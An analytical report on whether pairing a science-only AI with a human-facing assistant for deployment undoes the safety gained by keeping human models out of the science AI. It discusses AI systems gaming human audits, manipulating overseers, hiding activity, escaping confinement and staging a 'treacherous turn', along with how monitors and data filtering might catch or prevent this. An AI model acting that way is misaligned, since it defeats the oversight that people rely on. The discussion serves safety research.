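# Does using human-facing AI for deployment undo the safety benefit of science-only AI?

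## Science-only AI and the work it leaves to others

Science-only AI is a proposal from AI safety research to build AI systems that work only on mathematics, science and engineering and learn as little as possible about people. Researchers writing in 2020 called it "STEM AI". Its appeal is that a system that doesn't understand what people believe or want would be poorly placed to deceive or manipulate them, but could still produce new medicines and machines.

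Discoveries change nothing until people adopt them, however. Somebody has to argue for a new technology, write the rules that govern it and get the organisations involved to act at about the same time. This takes an understanding of people, which a science-only AI lacks by design. General AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have that understanding, so they are natural candidates for the job. But if the science-only AI was safe because it lacked knowledge of people, adding a second AI that has plenty of it may undo that safety. Defenders of the plan can reply that an assistant with a small, clearly defined job carries much less risk than one powerful AI that understands both physics and people.

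### Human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, supplied the term central to the dispute. Kumar was a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. By "human models" they meant models of human values that a system learns from what people say they want, how they behave or what they approve of, and also models that imitate other aspects of human thought. Their example is a very accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

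Such a predictor captures how people judge outcomes with limited time and information, which can differ from what they would want after careful thought. A system that predicts its judges well may end up aiming for a favourable judgement rather than a good outcome. The authors therefore want an independent audit, meaning a human check of an AI's output that the AI cannot pass on appearance alone, either because its training did not shape it to please the checker or because it lacks the knowledge to do so.

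A slightly wider definition of a human model works better for the question of deployment. It covers anything in an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do, whether developers built it in deliberately or the system picked it up as a by-product. By-products matter because even very abstract tasks leak some information about the people who set them, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede.

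Human modelling comes in degrees. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, suggested rating systems for it from 0 to 10. He held that a system's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback in training. Garrabrant got him to qualify this by separating feedback on whether an answer is right, which can carry almost no information about people, from feedback on how the system reasoned, which carries a good deal. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold (he said he had made the number up), but might add only one per cent in a sales or marketing system, whose task already involves so much information about people. Developers who want a science-only AI with little human modelling therefore have to consider the training method as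 well as the subject matter. They also have to consider the type of data, since Kumar and Garrabrant expect far less human modelling from an AI that trains in a computer-generated virtual world than from one that trains on human text and video.

In this report, "the restriction" means the rule that keeps human models out of a science-only AI. A human-facing assistant, by contrast, is a general AI model that converses with people and writes for them, and it has to model them well to do either.

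### Hubinger's STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, described a way to build a science-only AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything outside its "sandbox" of technical problems. He expected that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick people.

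He did not think the restriction made the system safe by itself. He evaluated each proposal in the overview on four criteria, including outer alignment, which is whether we would like a system that really did pursue its training objective. STEM AI probably fails this test. An AI that solved technical problems as well as possible would have reasons to pursue goals that conflict with those of humans, because some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal.

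The hope rests on inner alignment, which concerns what the trained model ends up trying to do. If the model never considers anything outside the sandbox, the dangerous limit may never be reached. Hubinger also saw a problem here: a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models that reason about more. He suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any optimisation process of its own or make sure that any such process is "myopic", meaning that it picks outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. In either case, he hoped that leaving out human models would make the condition easier to enforce, partly because a system that models agents such as humans is more prone to become an agent. In his account, the restriction therefore makes the rest of the safety work more manageable as well as removing an ability.

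His other two tests concern competitiveness. One is whether a leading developer could train the system without losing its lead, and in 2020 Hubinger left open how well machine learning on technical problems would keep up with areas such as language modelling. In late 2026 science-only AI remains a proposal at the frontier, and the strongest AI results in mathematics come from general models. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), by Harrison Dupré, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's assistant Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*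 (2026). The collection of new theorems in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* came from an internal frontier model that the company is preparing for release. In December OpenAI added a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a question about four-dimensional spheres, which GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers.

The last test is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI for, which Hubinger called one of the biggest sticking points. Confining the system to technical problems could massively limit its uses. He was prepared to accept that because he thought the gains from solving problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. He found it harder to accept that a STEM AI cannot help to align the next AI, since its safety depends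 on not thinking about humans at all, including how to align AIs with them. It might even leave the world worse off by making powerful AI easier to build without helping to make it safe.

Hubinger lists curing major illnesses among the possible benefits, moving to it directly from solved technical problems. Getting from a protein's structure to a cured patient also takes trials, regulators, hospitals and someone to pay. His overview says little about who would do that work. He comes closest to addressing this when he discusses microscope AI, a related proposal in which people study the inside of a trained model to find out what it has learned, then act on that knowledge themselves. He remarks that keeping a human in the loop is a fairly small burden when only a few high-quality decisions are needed, and that people may have an advantage in negotiating with other people. Both remarks also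 apply to science-only AI, but adopting a technology usually takes a very large number of decisions, most of them local and routine.

### The work left over

Deployment work is the persuasion, policy drafting and coordination needed before a technical result can be put to use. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this problem under the heading "Usefulness". They asked how anyone would get from solving theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building objects to specification, atom by atom) to a better future. Access to a superhuman machine that has no information about its users' values does not ensure that those values will prevail, whether a few people have access or everyone does.

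Part of the difficulty comes before the AI starts work. Somebody has to turn a useful aim into a precise technical problem that does not refer to people. The essay against human models leaves this translation to humans alone or to systems that do not model humans, so a human-facing assistant could not do it. The essay sets no matching rule for the other end, where somebody has to turn the technical answer back into a change in how people live. Whether an assistant may help there is therefore an open question, even for someone who accepts everything in the essay.

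Shah, replying to the essay in 2019, thought the loss of usefulness was more fundamental. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours an AI system could have, so *n* bits leave one part in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The most useful systems will be those that acquire the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that knows so much about what people want can already model humans. A system that avoids human models must manage with fewer bits, and Shah expected this to limit what it could do in many fields.

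Shah thought the research mattered mostly in a future where one group gets far ahead of the rest and uses its AI for a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention that, among other things, stops others from building dangerous AI. The AI would have to help "without being able to consider how human society will respond" to anything it did, so people would have to devise the plan and the AI could only contribute particular capabilities, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be very hard to do, though he admitted that he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

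His scenario is extreme, but the limitation he identified also applies in ordinary life. An engineer can ask a science-only AI what a filter does to a virus, but the AI can't usefully predict what a teachers' union will do about the filter.

In the conversation that Bensinger published two years later, Garrabrant gave a small but non-negligible probability that systems without human models could be enough to "save the world". When a listener pressed him for a plausible story, he said he had no good one in terms of physics as it exists today, and his best suggestion was to use such a system to work out brain scanning. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic but still favoured steering AI towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, rather than sales and marketing. Much deployment work is a form of sales and marketing, so it falls among the tasks that need more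 human modelling.

### An air cleaner for schools

In a hypothetical case, a public health agency gives a science-only AI an air-cleaning problem, specified by room sizes, air flows, the sizes of the particles that carry viruses, and limits on noise, power and cost. The noise limit reflects a human need, since children must be able to hear the teacher, but the AI receives only a number of decibels. It returns a design for a system that would sharply cut airborne infection in classrooms, with drawings, a parts list and performance predictions. Engineers build and test a few units, and the predictions hold.

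At this point no school has cleaner air. School boards have to pay for the units, and a board with a leaking roof will want to know why it should buy them first. Whoever makes the case has to work out which members worry about the budget, which about absences and which about angry parents. Someone also has to redraft building codes, because a code that sets requirements for outdoor air may give a school no credit for cleaning its indoor air. The drafter must find wording that inspectors can apply with the instruments they carry and foresee how a contractor who wants to save money will interpret it.

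Deployment can also stall because each party waits for another to move first. Manufacturers hesitate to invest in a production line before a test standard exists, while standards bodies see no urgency in writing a standard for a product that nobody sells. Somebody has to find out what each would agree to if the others agreed as well. A competent official could do all of this work, but the hard part of each task is predicting how people will act.

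The agency could organise the whole project in three ways:

- A single general AI does everything. It designs the air cleaner, writes to the school boards, drafts the code and conducts the talks with manufacturers.
- A science-only AI designs the air cleaner and people do the deployment work, with narrow tools at most. This is the human-staffed arrangement.
- A science-only AI designs the air cleaner and a human-facing assistant does the deployment work. The two AIs, together with the people who pass material between them, make up the combined system.

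In the combined system, the assistant does only the deployment work for results that another system produced. This is called an adoption role. The assistant does not choose the research problem or alter the design. Joining systems so that one uses the output of another is called composition.

How risky the combined system looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. It looks safer than a single general AI, because the scientific ability and the model of people sit in different machines, but riskier than the human-staffed arrangement, because it adds a capable artificial model of people to a project that had managed without one. The human-staffed project would have moved slowly, though, since a country may have thousands of school boards and each will want an answer to its own objections.

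### The objection in four premises

In its full form the objection runs as follows:

1. The safety benefit of a science-only AI comes from the absence of a capable human model.
2. Deployment work needs a capable human model.
3. Giving deployment work to a human-facing assistant puts a capable human model back.
4. The hazards depend on what the combined system can do, and not on which part of it holds the human model.

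Conclusion: using a human-facing assistant for deployment work undoes the safety benefit of the restriction.

The argument looks valid, or close to it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with a premise or show that it supports less than it seems to. Premise 1 leaves some room for this. On Hubinger's account, the absence of human models also makes the science-only AI easier to inspect and easier to keep from becoming an agent. An assistant that writes letters to school boards does not obviously make either task harder. If part of the benefit comes from these effects, the conclusion should be that the assistant undoes some of the benefit, and the question becomes how much.

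Premise 2 is true of the air cleaner on any reasonable reading, but it leaves open where the understanding of people comes from. Officials, teachers and engineers already understand other people well, so the human-staffed arrangement satisfies the premise without a human-facing assistant. The agency's reasons for using one are therefore cost and speed.

Premise 3 is true almost by definition of a human-facing assistant, but it doesn't specify what else the assistant has. For example, an assistant may understand school boards very well but have no way to change the design of the air cleaner.

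The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. In its favour, a school board deals with the project as a whole. If the design has a flaw that the tests missed, and the assistant writes a persuasive case for buying it, the board is just as wrong as if one AI had done both jobs, and the children are affected in the same way even if neither AI set out to mislead anyone. The case against the premise is that a joint ability requires some link between the two AIs. The science-only AI cannot use the assistant's understanding of people unless it receives that understanding or the assistant acts on its behalf. Defenders of a narrow adoption role have to hold that an assistant which sees only a finished, tested design and sends nothing back gives the science-only AI no such help.

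## The hazards the restriction removes

According to premise 1 of the objection, a science-only AI is safer because it lacks a capable human model. An assistant can undo only a benefit that the restriction provided, so the size of that benefit matters. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant described six hazards that human models create or make worse. Some are much more serious than others, and the restriction removes some more completely.

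### Weaker audits

The essay's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Developers have built a very capable AI. They aren't sure it is safe, but they are confident enough to try it. They run it in isolation on data from an invented city and study the output, then repeat the test with stranger cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time it returns a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and figures supporting it. The developers must then decide whether to feed in the real city's data and build the result.

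Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AI had no human model. Such an AI has only its knowledge of transit, so when its design looks good, the most likely reason is that it is good. An AI with a human model can also win approval by giving planners what they like to see. Good designs and likeable designs overlap a lot, but the developers may not notice when a design is likeable but not good, because they also judge it by how it looks.

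Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 30% of an AI's designs are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones look good to reviewers. Out of 1,000 designs, 270 good ones and 70 bad ones pass the review. The probability that a good-looking design really is good is then

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Now suppose the AI understands its reviewers well enough to make 60% of its bad designs look good. The same 270 good designs pass, but so do 420 bad ones. The probability that a design that passes review is good falls to 0.27 / 0.69, or about 0.39, even though the designs are no worse than before.

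The human model has made a favourable review weaker evidence that a design is good. At first a good design was nine times as likely as a bad one to look good, and now it is only one and a half times as likely. If the AI could make 90% of its bad designs look good, a favourable review would provide no information, and the probability that the design is good would return to 30%, its value before the review.

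A human model could make up for this if it improved the designs enough. With the weakened review, the AI would need to produce good designs 72% of the time, instead of 30%, for a favourable review to be as reliable as it was originally. That is a large improvement, but perhaps not an absurd one for a transit system, since an AI that knows how passengers behave has an obvious advantage in designing for them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks well.

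The calculation also assumes that the review consists of human judgement. Engineers can test the air cleaner for schools with a particle counter, whose readings don't depend on what anyone finds convincing. The restriction therefore helps most with audits of designs that nobody can test cheaply, such as a city's transit system, and less with audits of designs that an instrument can check. Even an instrument covers only the conditions that the engineers choose to test, so an air cleaner may perform perfectly in a two-week trial and clog after two years.

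The restriction also doesn't make an audit fully independent. When reviewers find a flaw, they reject the design, debug the AI and run it again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". They consider it a weaker pressure than the one inside an AI that uses a human model to search for designs, because such an AI weighs human approval far more often than any review team could. They compare that AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past tests. The student's score shows an ability to pass tests, and a higher score may reveal less about the student's knowledge of the subject.

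### Bugs that involve people

Three more hazards come from faulty implementation. Developers with a correct theory of how to build safe AI might still make mistakes in the code. A bug changes how an AI's behaviour depends on its knowledge, so Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that a buggy AI knew little about human preferences.

Wrongly encoded values are the simplest case. The developers want the AI to complete a limited task, but through some mistake it pursues an objective without limit. In the essay's toy example, the developers get a plus or minus sign wrong. With that error, an AI meant to solve puzzles would try to solve as few as possible and merely be useless, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would try to satisfy them as little as possible, so it would look for whatever people most dread. An AI that solved puzzles without limit could also do enormous damage by using up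 resources that people need. The claim is only that the very worst outcomes are less likely when the AI doesn't have information about people, because those outcomes depend on it.

Manipulation covers anything an AI might do to get around the people in charge of it, including hiding its activity and breaking into computer systems they believed were secure. A good psychological model helps with all of this because it lets the AI predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. It helps less with breaking into computers, which often takes technical knowledge more than psychology, and an AI trained on engineering could have plenty of that knowledge. The restriction would probably hamper an AI that had to talk its way out of confinement more than one that could exploit a software flaw.

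Any outsider who is able to hurt people can put pressure on an AI that cares about what people care about, for instance by threatening to poison a reservoir unless the AI hands over a design. An AI that cares only about theorems is a poor target for this kind of blackmail. The hazard grows as developers get better at giving AI systems human values, because the threat works only if the AI has those values. When such a threat succeeds, the failure is in the security around the system.

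### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

The remaining two hazards depend on the idea that modelling human preferences makes an AI more likely to simulate something like a person.

"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally. If so, an AI that tested a frightening leaflet on a thousand detailed simulated readers could be frightening a thousand beings that matter morally. The restriction makes this less likely, although an AI could presumably simulate a suffering mind that isn't modeled on a human.

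Unexpected agents are parts of an AI that pursue aims of their own. To predict someone who chooses actions for their consequences, an AI may search through many possible reasoners of that kind and end up running one. Kumar and Garrabrant think that predicting human preferences well makes this only slightly more likely. By their estimate, this hazard adds little support to premise 1.

### What overseers can tell apart

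In the conversation with Shah published in 2021, Garrabrant said the essay had left out what he now thought was the strongest reason to avoid human models. He guessed that after 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to look inside an AI and distinguish superhuman thinking about physics from thinking about people. He had no hope that they would learn to distinguish an AI that thinks about people for a legitimate purpose from one that is trying to manipulate them. An honest adviser and a con artist both have to work out what their listener believes and how the listener will react.

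Garrabrant therefore wanted a boundary that overseers could monitor. If an AI may not think about people at all, any sign that it is doing so is a reason to stop it. That sign means very little if the AI is allowed to think about people for good reasons. For example, an assistant that writes to school boards about air cleaners would show the sign in every letter, as part of its normal work.

Garrabrant's later argument supports premise 1 differently from the essay's six hazards, which concern what an AI with a human model might do or contain. The later argument is about what people can verify. It would apply even to an AI that had no wish to manipulate anyone, because its overseers couldn't confirm that it had no such wish.

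Nobody yet has the kind of detector Garrabrant had in mind. He compared it to a technique for making credit scoring fairer, in which engineers check whether they can infer an applicant's race from the last layer of a neural network, then train the network until they can't. He wanted a similar but much better technique for an AI's thinking about people. He sometimes described the target as mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, but he thought it was intractable to compute and suspected that the right concept did not exist yet.

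Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as the behaviour developers want comes closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about solving the problem. Overseers could train the AI against difficult cases, search the network for signs of deception and examine what the AI would have done in other circumstances. He also relied on feedback about how the AI reasons, the type of feedback that brings in the most information about people.

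The restriction creates a safety risk of its own here. If developers withhold that feedback, the AI must discover how to reason through some broad search, which Garrabrant likened to running an evolution. The AI may end up thinking in an alien way that its developers struggle to follow. Garrabrant accepted this. He thought the two approaches had different kinds of risk, was unsure which risk was greater, and wanted researchers to investigate both. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well oversight can work. Anyone who shares Shah's optimism about oversight will think that the restriction has fairly little benefit to lose if an assistant undoes it.

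### What the restriction never secured

Some dangers remain even if developers remove every trace of a human model from the science-only AI. These dangers exist whether or not a human-facing assistant is used for deployment, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to the assistant.

One of these is Hubinger's worry that the AI could create other models that consider things outside its sandbox. A safety guarantee for any AI is hard to extend to the models it builds, but he thought the difficulty was particularly bad for this proposal. It could arise without ill intent. In the school example, the agency might ask for a program to control the air cleaners, and the best program might learn when teachers open the windows. The science-only AI would then have produced a small human model while working only on air flow.

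Shah mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than humans would be safer without human models, since it could hardly carry out a "treacherous turn" (in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to act against its overseers) if it didn't understand the overseers. But he was far more afraid of the science-only version when he considered an arbitrarily intelligent AI. If it had goals, it would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on the approach forever, and both men were content with a method that postpones the problem. The restriction is at best a temporary protection, and people would need to find a better one while it lasts.

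An AI might also understand agents in general without knowing anything specific about humans. When a listener raised this case, Garrabrant said that such thinking was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. He feared that nothing very powerful might be possible without it. Shah would have forbidden it too, but a rule that bans only human models would allow it.

The task itself can also give the AI information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that it is hard to specify a transit system without describing the people who will use it. Even in a problem as physical as air cleaning, the room sizes, noise limit and cost limit together suggest creatures of a certain size who gather in groups, need to hear one another and have little money to spend. A few such clues are far less than the AI would need to manipulate a school board. But they would accumulate if the agency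 sent it hundreds of problems, and more so if the agency explained why it had rejected earlier answers.

Finally, people can misuse what the AI produces. An AI that understands how a virus spreads through a classroom knows something about how to spread it, and an AI with no model of humans cannot guess what its user intends. In the 2021 discussion, one listener imagined somebody inventing nuclear weapons in 1800 and using them to gain influence. Another couldn't see how that person would take over the world without massive collateral damage.

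Science-only AI could make unsafe AI easier to build. To reduce this risk, Hubinger suggested using it mainly to develop technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer), but he was unsure that this would help. Emulation would also be in tension with the restriction, since a working copy of a brain is about as complete a human model as anyone could make.

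### Removing a subject from training

The argument so far depends on developers being able to keep human models out. Nobody has tried this at scale, but researchers have trained language models on data that leaves out other subjects, especially medicine and dangerous biology, and the results give some idea of how well it might work.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. On questions that required a model to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer.

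The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then been treated to suppress it. But they could still use the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it, because filtering removes a model's knowledge without removing its ability to understand what it is told.

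O'Brien and colleagues also asked why filtering worked here when other teams had found it unreliable against toxic language. They suspect that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If so, knowledge of people looks hard to filter out, because it comes from nearly everything people write, even physics papers, which are written to convince other people. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little ordinary text. The evidence therefore favours training on proofs, measurements and simulations from the start over cleaning up human writing.

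Small fragments of unwanted text can also teach a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore tested filtering individual tokens of medical text as well as whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for restricting very large ones.

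Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier reading the filtered models' internal states could still distinguish medical words from other words, almost as well as it could with unfiltered models. They think the models were separating familiar from unfamiliar words, since the classifiers had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A trace of a subject inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model knows much about it. Garrabrant's detector for thinking about people would need to distinguish understanding from recognition, or it would flag models that know almost nothing about people.

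Developers would also have to decide which pieces of text carry information about people, and they would certainly miss some. Two related methods are designed to tolerate such gaps. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to direct what a model learns about a subject into a chosen set of parameters, so that the knowledge can be removed later. The method worked well despite labelling errors in tests on biology articles from Wikipedia. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that uses separate modules, tested in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It removed unwanted abilities as effectively as filtering, and removed far more than filtering when only part of the data had labels.

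Models can very quickly regain some of what they lost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on text with medical documents filtered out. It needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then tried following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens, with little effect on general performance.

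Even the higher figure is far smaller than the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning only their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer hard questions about biological threats. The worry for a science-only AI lies between these two cases. It could quickly learn roughly how people write and argue, and that might already help it somewhat in persuading them.

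Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese AI company Moonshot took material related to cyberattacks out of a frontier model's training to limit misuse after the model's release in October 2026. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

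At least two factors likely explain why so much of the skill survived. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model shares K3's base and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts probably left K3's existing knowledge in place. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model that gets better at writing software is likely to get better at finding flaws in it.

The same overlap would make the restriction easier to apply in some fields than in others. An AI could learn theorem proving from formal proofs alone, since it has little to do with people, while medicine and transport involve people much more. The most abstract work is therefore the easiest to keep free of human models, but its results are often the furthest from practical use and leave the most deployment work to others.

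### Where each hazard needs its human model

Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether an AI should model people, and then to do it either very well or not at all. In the combined system, the assistant models people and the science-only AI doesn't, so using the assistant for deployment doesn't bring back all the hazards at once.

Some of these hazards can arise if any part of the combined system has a model of humans. Others reach full severity only when the same AI has both a model of humans and great scientific ability, and the table marks these as needing the model inside the science-only AI. This classification assumes that the human-facing assistant does none of the scientific work. That assumption needs defending in late 2026, because the general models behind such assistants are also producing the strongest results in mathematics.

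| Hazard | Where the human model has to be | If only the assistant has one |
|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Anywhere in the combined system | The assistant can make a bad design look good to people who rely on its account |
| Wrongly encoded values | Inside the science-only AI | The assistant may have distorted aims, but lacks new technology of its own to pursue them |
| Manipulation | Anywhere in the combined system | The assistant can mislead people by itself |
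| Threats | Inside the science-only AI | A blackmailer gains only the help that the assistant can give |
| Mind crime | Anywhere in the combined system | Mistreating a simulated mind is equally wrong in either AI |
| Unexpected agents | Inside the science-only AI | An agent that arises in the assistant has only the assistant's abilities |
| Overseers can't tell honest from manipulative thinking | Inside the science-only AI | Overseers can still forbid all thinking about people in the science-only AI, but not in the assistant |
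| Misuse of the technology by people | Nowhere | The danger exists with or without an assistant |

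## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Premise 4 makes two claims. The first is that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole, so checking the two AIs separately can't establish that the combined system is safe. The second is that once the combined system has a dangerous mix of abilities, it doesn't matter how those abilities are divided between the two AIs. The case for the first claim is strong, much stronger than the case for the second.

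### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together. The proof represents each capability as a point and connects the points with rules. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or reading a database. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it fires only when all of its inputs are present. Its outputs then stay available and can serve as inputs to other rules.

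The closure of a set *A* is everything reachable from *A* by applying the rules. The procedure for finding it starts with *C*₀ = *A*. Each step adds to *C*ᵢ the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in *C*ᵢ, which gives *C*ᵢ₊₁, and the procedure ends when a step adds nothing new.

Spera's worked example is an AI system that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the traveller's profile. Understanding the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock a price comparison, which leads to bookings, insurance and eventually a discounted package, for a closure of 12 capabilities. An agent that starts with only the ability to understand the request would reach four of these, and an agent that starts with only the profile would reach one. Combined, the two agents reach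 all 12, seven more than they reach separately.

A set of capabilities counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, which produces *f* from *u*₁ and *u*₂ together. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, because the rule doesn't apply and the closure contains only the capability the agent already has. If the two agents combine their capabilities, they have {*u*₁, *u*₂}, the rule applies, and the closure is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

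The result requires a rule with more than one input. If every rule had a single input, any path to *f* would start from a capability that one of the agents already had, and that agent could follow it alone.

The air-cleaner project for schools has the same structure. Suppose the agency forbids one harmless thing, a classroom air cleaner that hums a tune. The science-only AI can design a fan that hums (*u*₁) but can't get it into a school. The assistant can get a school board to buy a product (*u*₂) but can't design one. The two AIs can put a humming air cleaner in a classroom only by working together. Putting an ordinary air cleaner in a classroom also takes both AIs, which is why the agency joined them. Any combined system worth building can do something that neither part can do alone. Whether it can also do something harmful depends on which abilities are combined.

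Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. It follows from work on logic in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine minor permissions into a major one. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a California company, and a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest in persuading people they need it. That interest doesn't matter for the three-capability proof, which is short enough to check by hand. The rest of the paper needs more care, because another theorem implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The three-capability example refutes this, since *u*₂ adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that already contains *u*₁.

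Spera examined 900 records of AI tasks that used several software tools and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. The figure pools two public datasets, with rates of 47.4% and 36.5%. For the dataset with the higher rate, a program inferred the dependencies and people checked a tenth of the sample. More importantly, the count includes every joint dependency, even harmless ones such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore suggests that the structure behind the proof is common in ordinary software, but it doesn't measure how often a combination of safe agents is dangerous.

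### Reach and likelihood

The closure in the theorem contains every capability that a group of agents can reach, whether the group would use it every day or once in a million years. Spera leaves a probabilistic version of the theorem as an open problem, so estimating the chance of harm requires other evidence.

Spera also assumes that agents pool their capabilities freely. A group's capabilities are the union of its members' capabilities, regardless of whether the members can contact each other, what they can send or whether a person has to approve their messages. In the humming fan example, the assistant therefore has the design as soon as the science-only AI does. In a real project, somebody has to pass the design on, and an engineer who hears the fan can refuse. The framework can't represent that refusal, because adding a member to a group, even a safety inspector, either enlarges the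 closure or leaves it the same.

The theorem therefore supports only part of premise 4. It proves that checking each AI separately can miss something, but it can't show that the division of abilities makes no difference, because Spera assumes as much by letting the agents pool everything.

Reach alone also gives the odd result that all three ways of organising the school project are equivalent. A single general AI with both *u*₁ and *u*₂ has the same closure as two AIs with one each, so the combined system is no worse than the single AI. The human-staffed arrangement has the same closure too, because Spera allows capabilities to come from people as well as software, and a competent official can persuade a school board to buy something. If only reach mattered, the restriction would lose its benefit as soon as any human acted on the science-only AI's work, whether or not the assistant was used.

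This is a problem for the objection, which depends on the restriction having a benefit to lose. Its proponents have to explain why an assistant is worse than an official who can reach the same outcomes. Perhaps the assistant persuades people in ways no official could match, or works too fast for anyone to stop a mistake. These worries are reasonable, but they concern how the system behaves and who controls it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

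### Safety outside the model

In 2024, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an informal case for judging whole systems. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that most questions about an AI model's safety can't be answered without specifying how and where people will use it. They gave the example of a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link but can otherwise be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is not in the model's input, so the only sure way to prevent the model from writing phishing emails is to block it from writing any emails.

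A letter to a school board about an air cleaner is similar. The same letter helps the board if the design is sound and misleads it if the air cleaner will clog after two years. An assistant that receives only a summary of the design can't tell whether its letter is misleading. Testing the assistant alone would miss the problem, as would testing the science-only AI for signs of persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents, such as an air cleaner that clogs. They also accepted that some material is harmful in any context and that work on the models themselves is useful. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, adds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. The science-only restriction is a safeguard in the model, and it can be worth having even if it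 doesn't guarantee that everything people build around the AI is safe.

Engineers who study accidents came to a similar view long before modern AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety science treats safety as an emergent property, which depends on how a system's parts interact. Accidents can happen even when no part has failed. In one of the paper's examples, Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of disasters caused by hypothetical future AI, so they may not welcome the use of their argument here, but it applies however capable the parts are.

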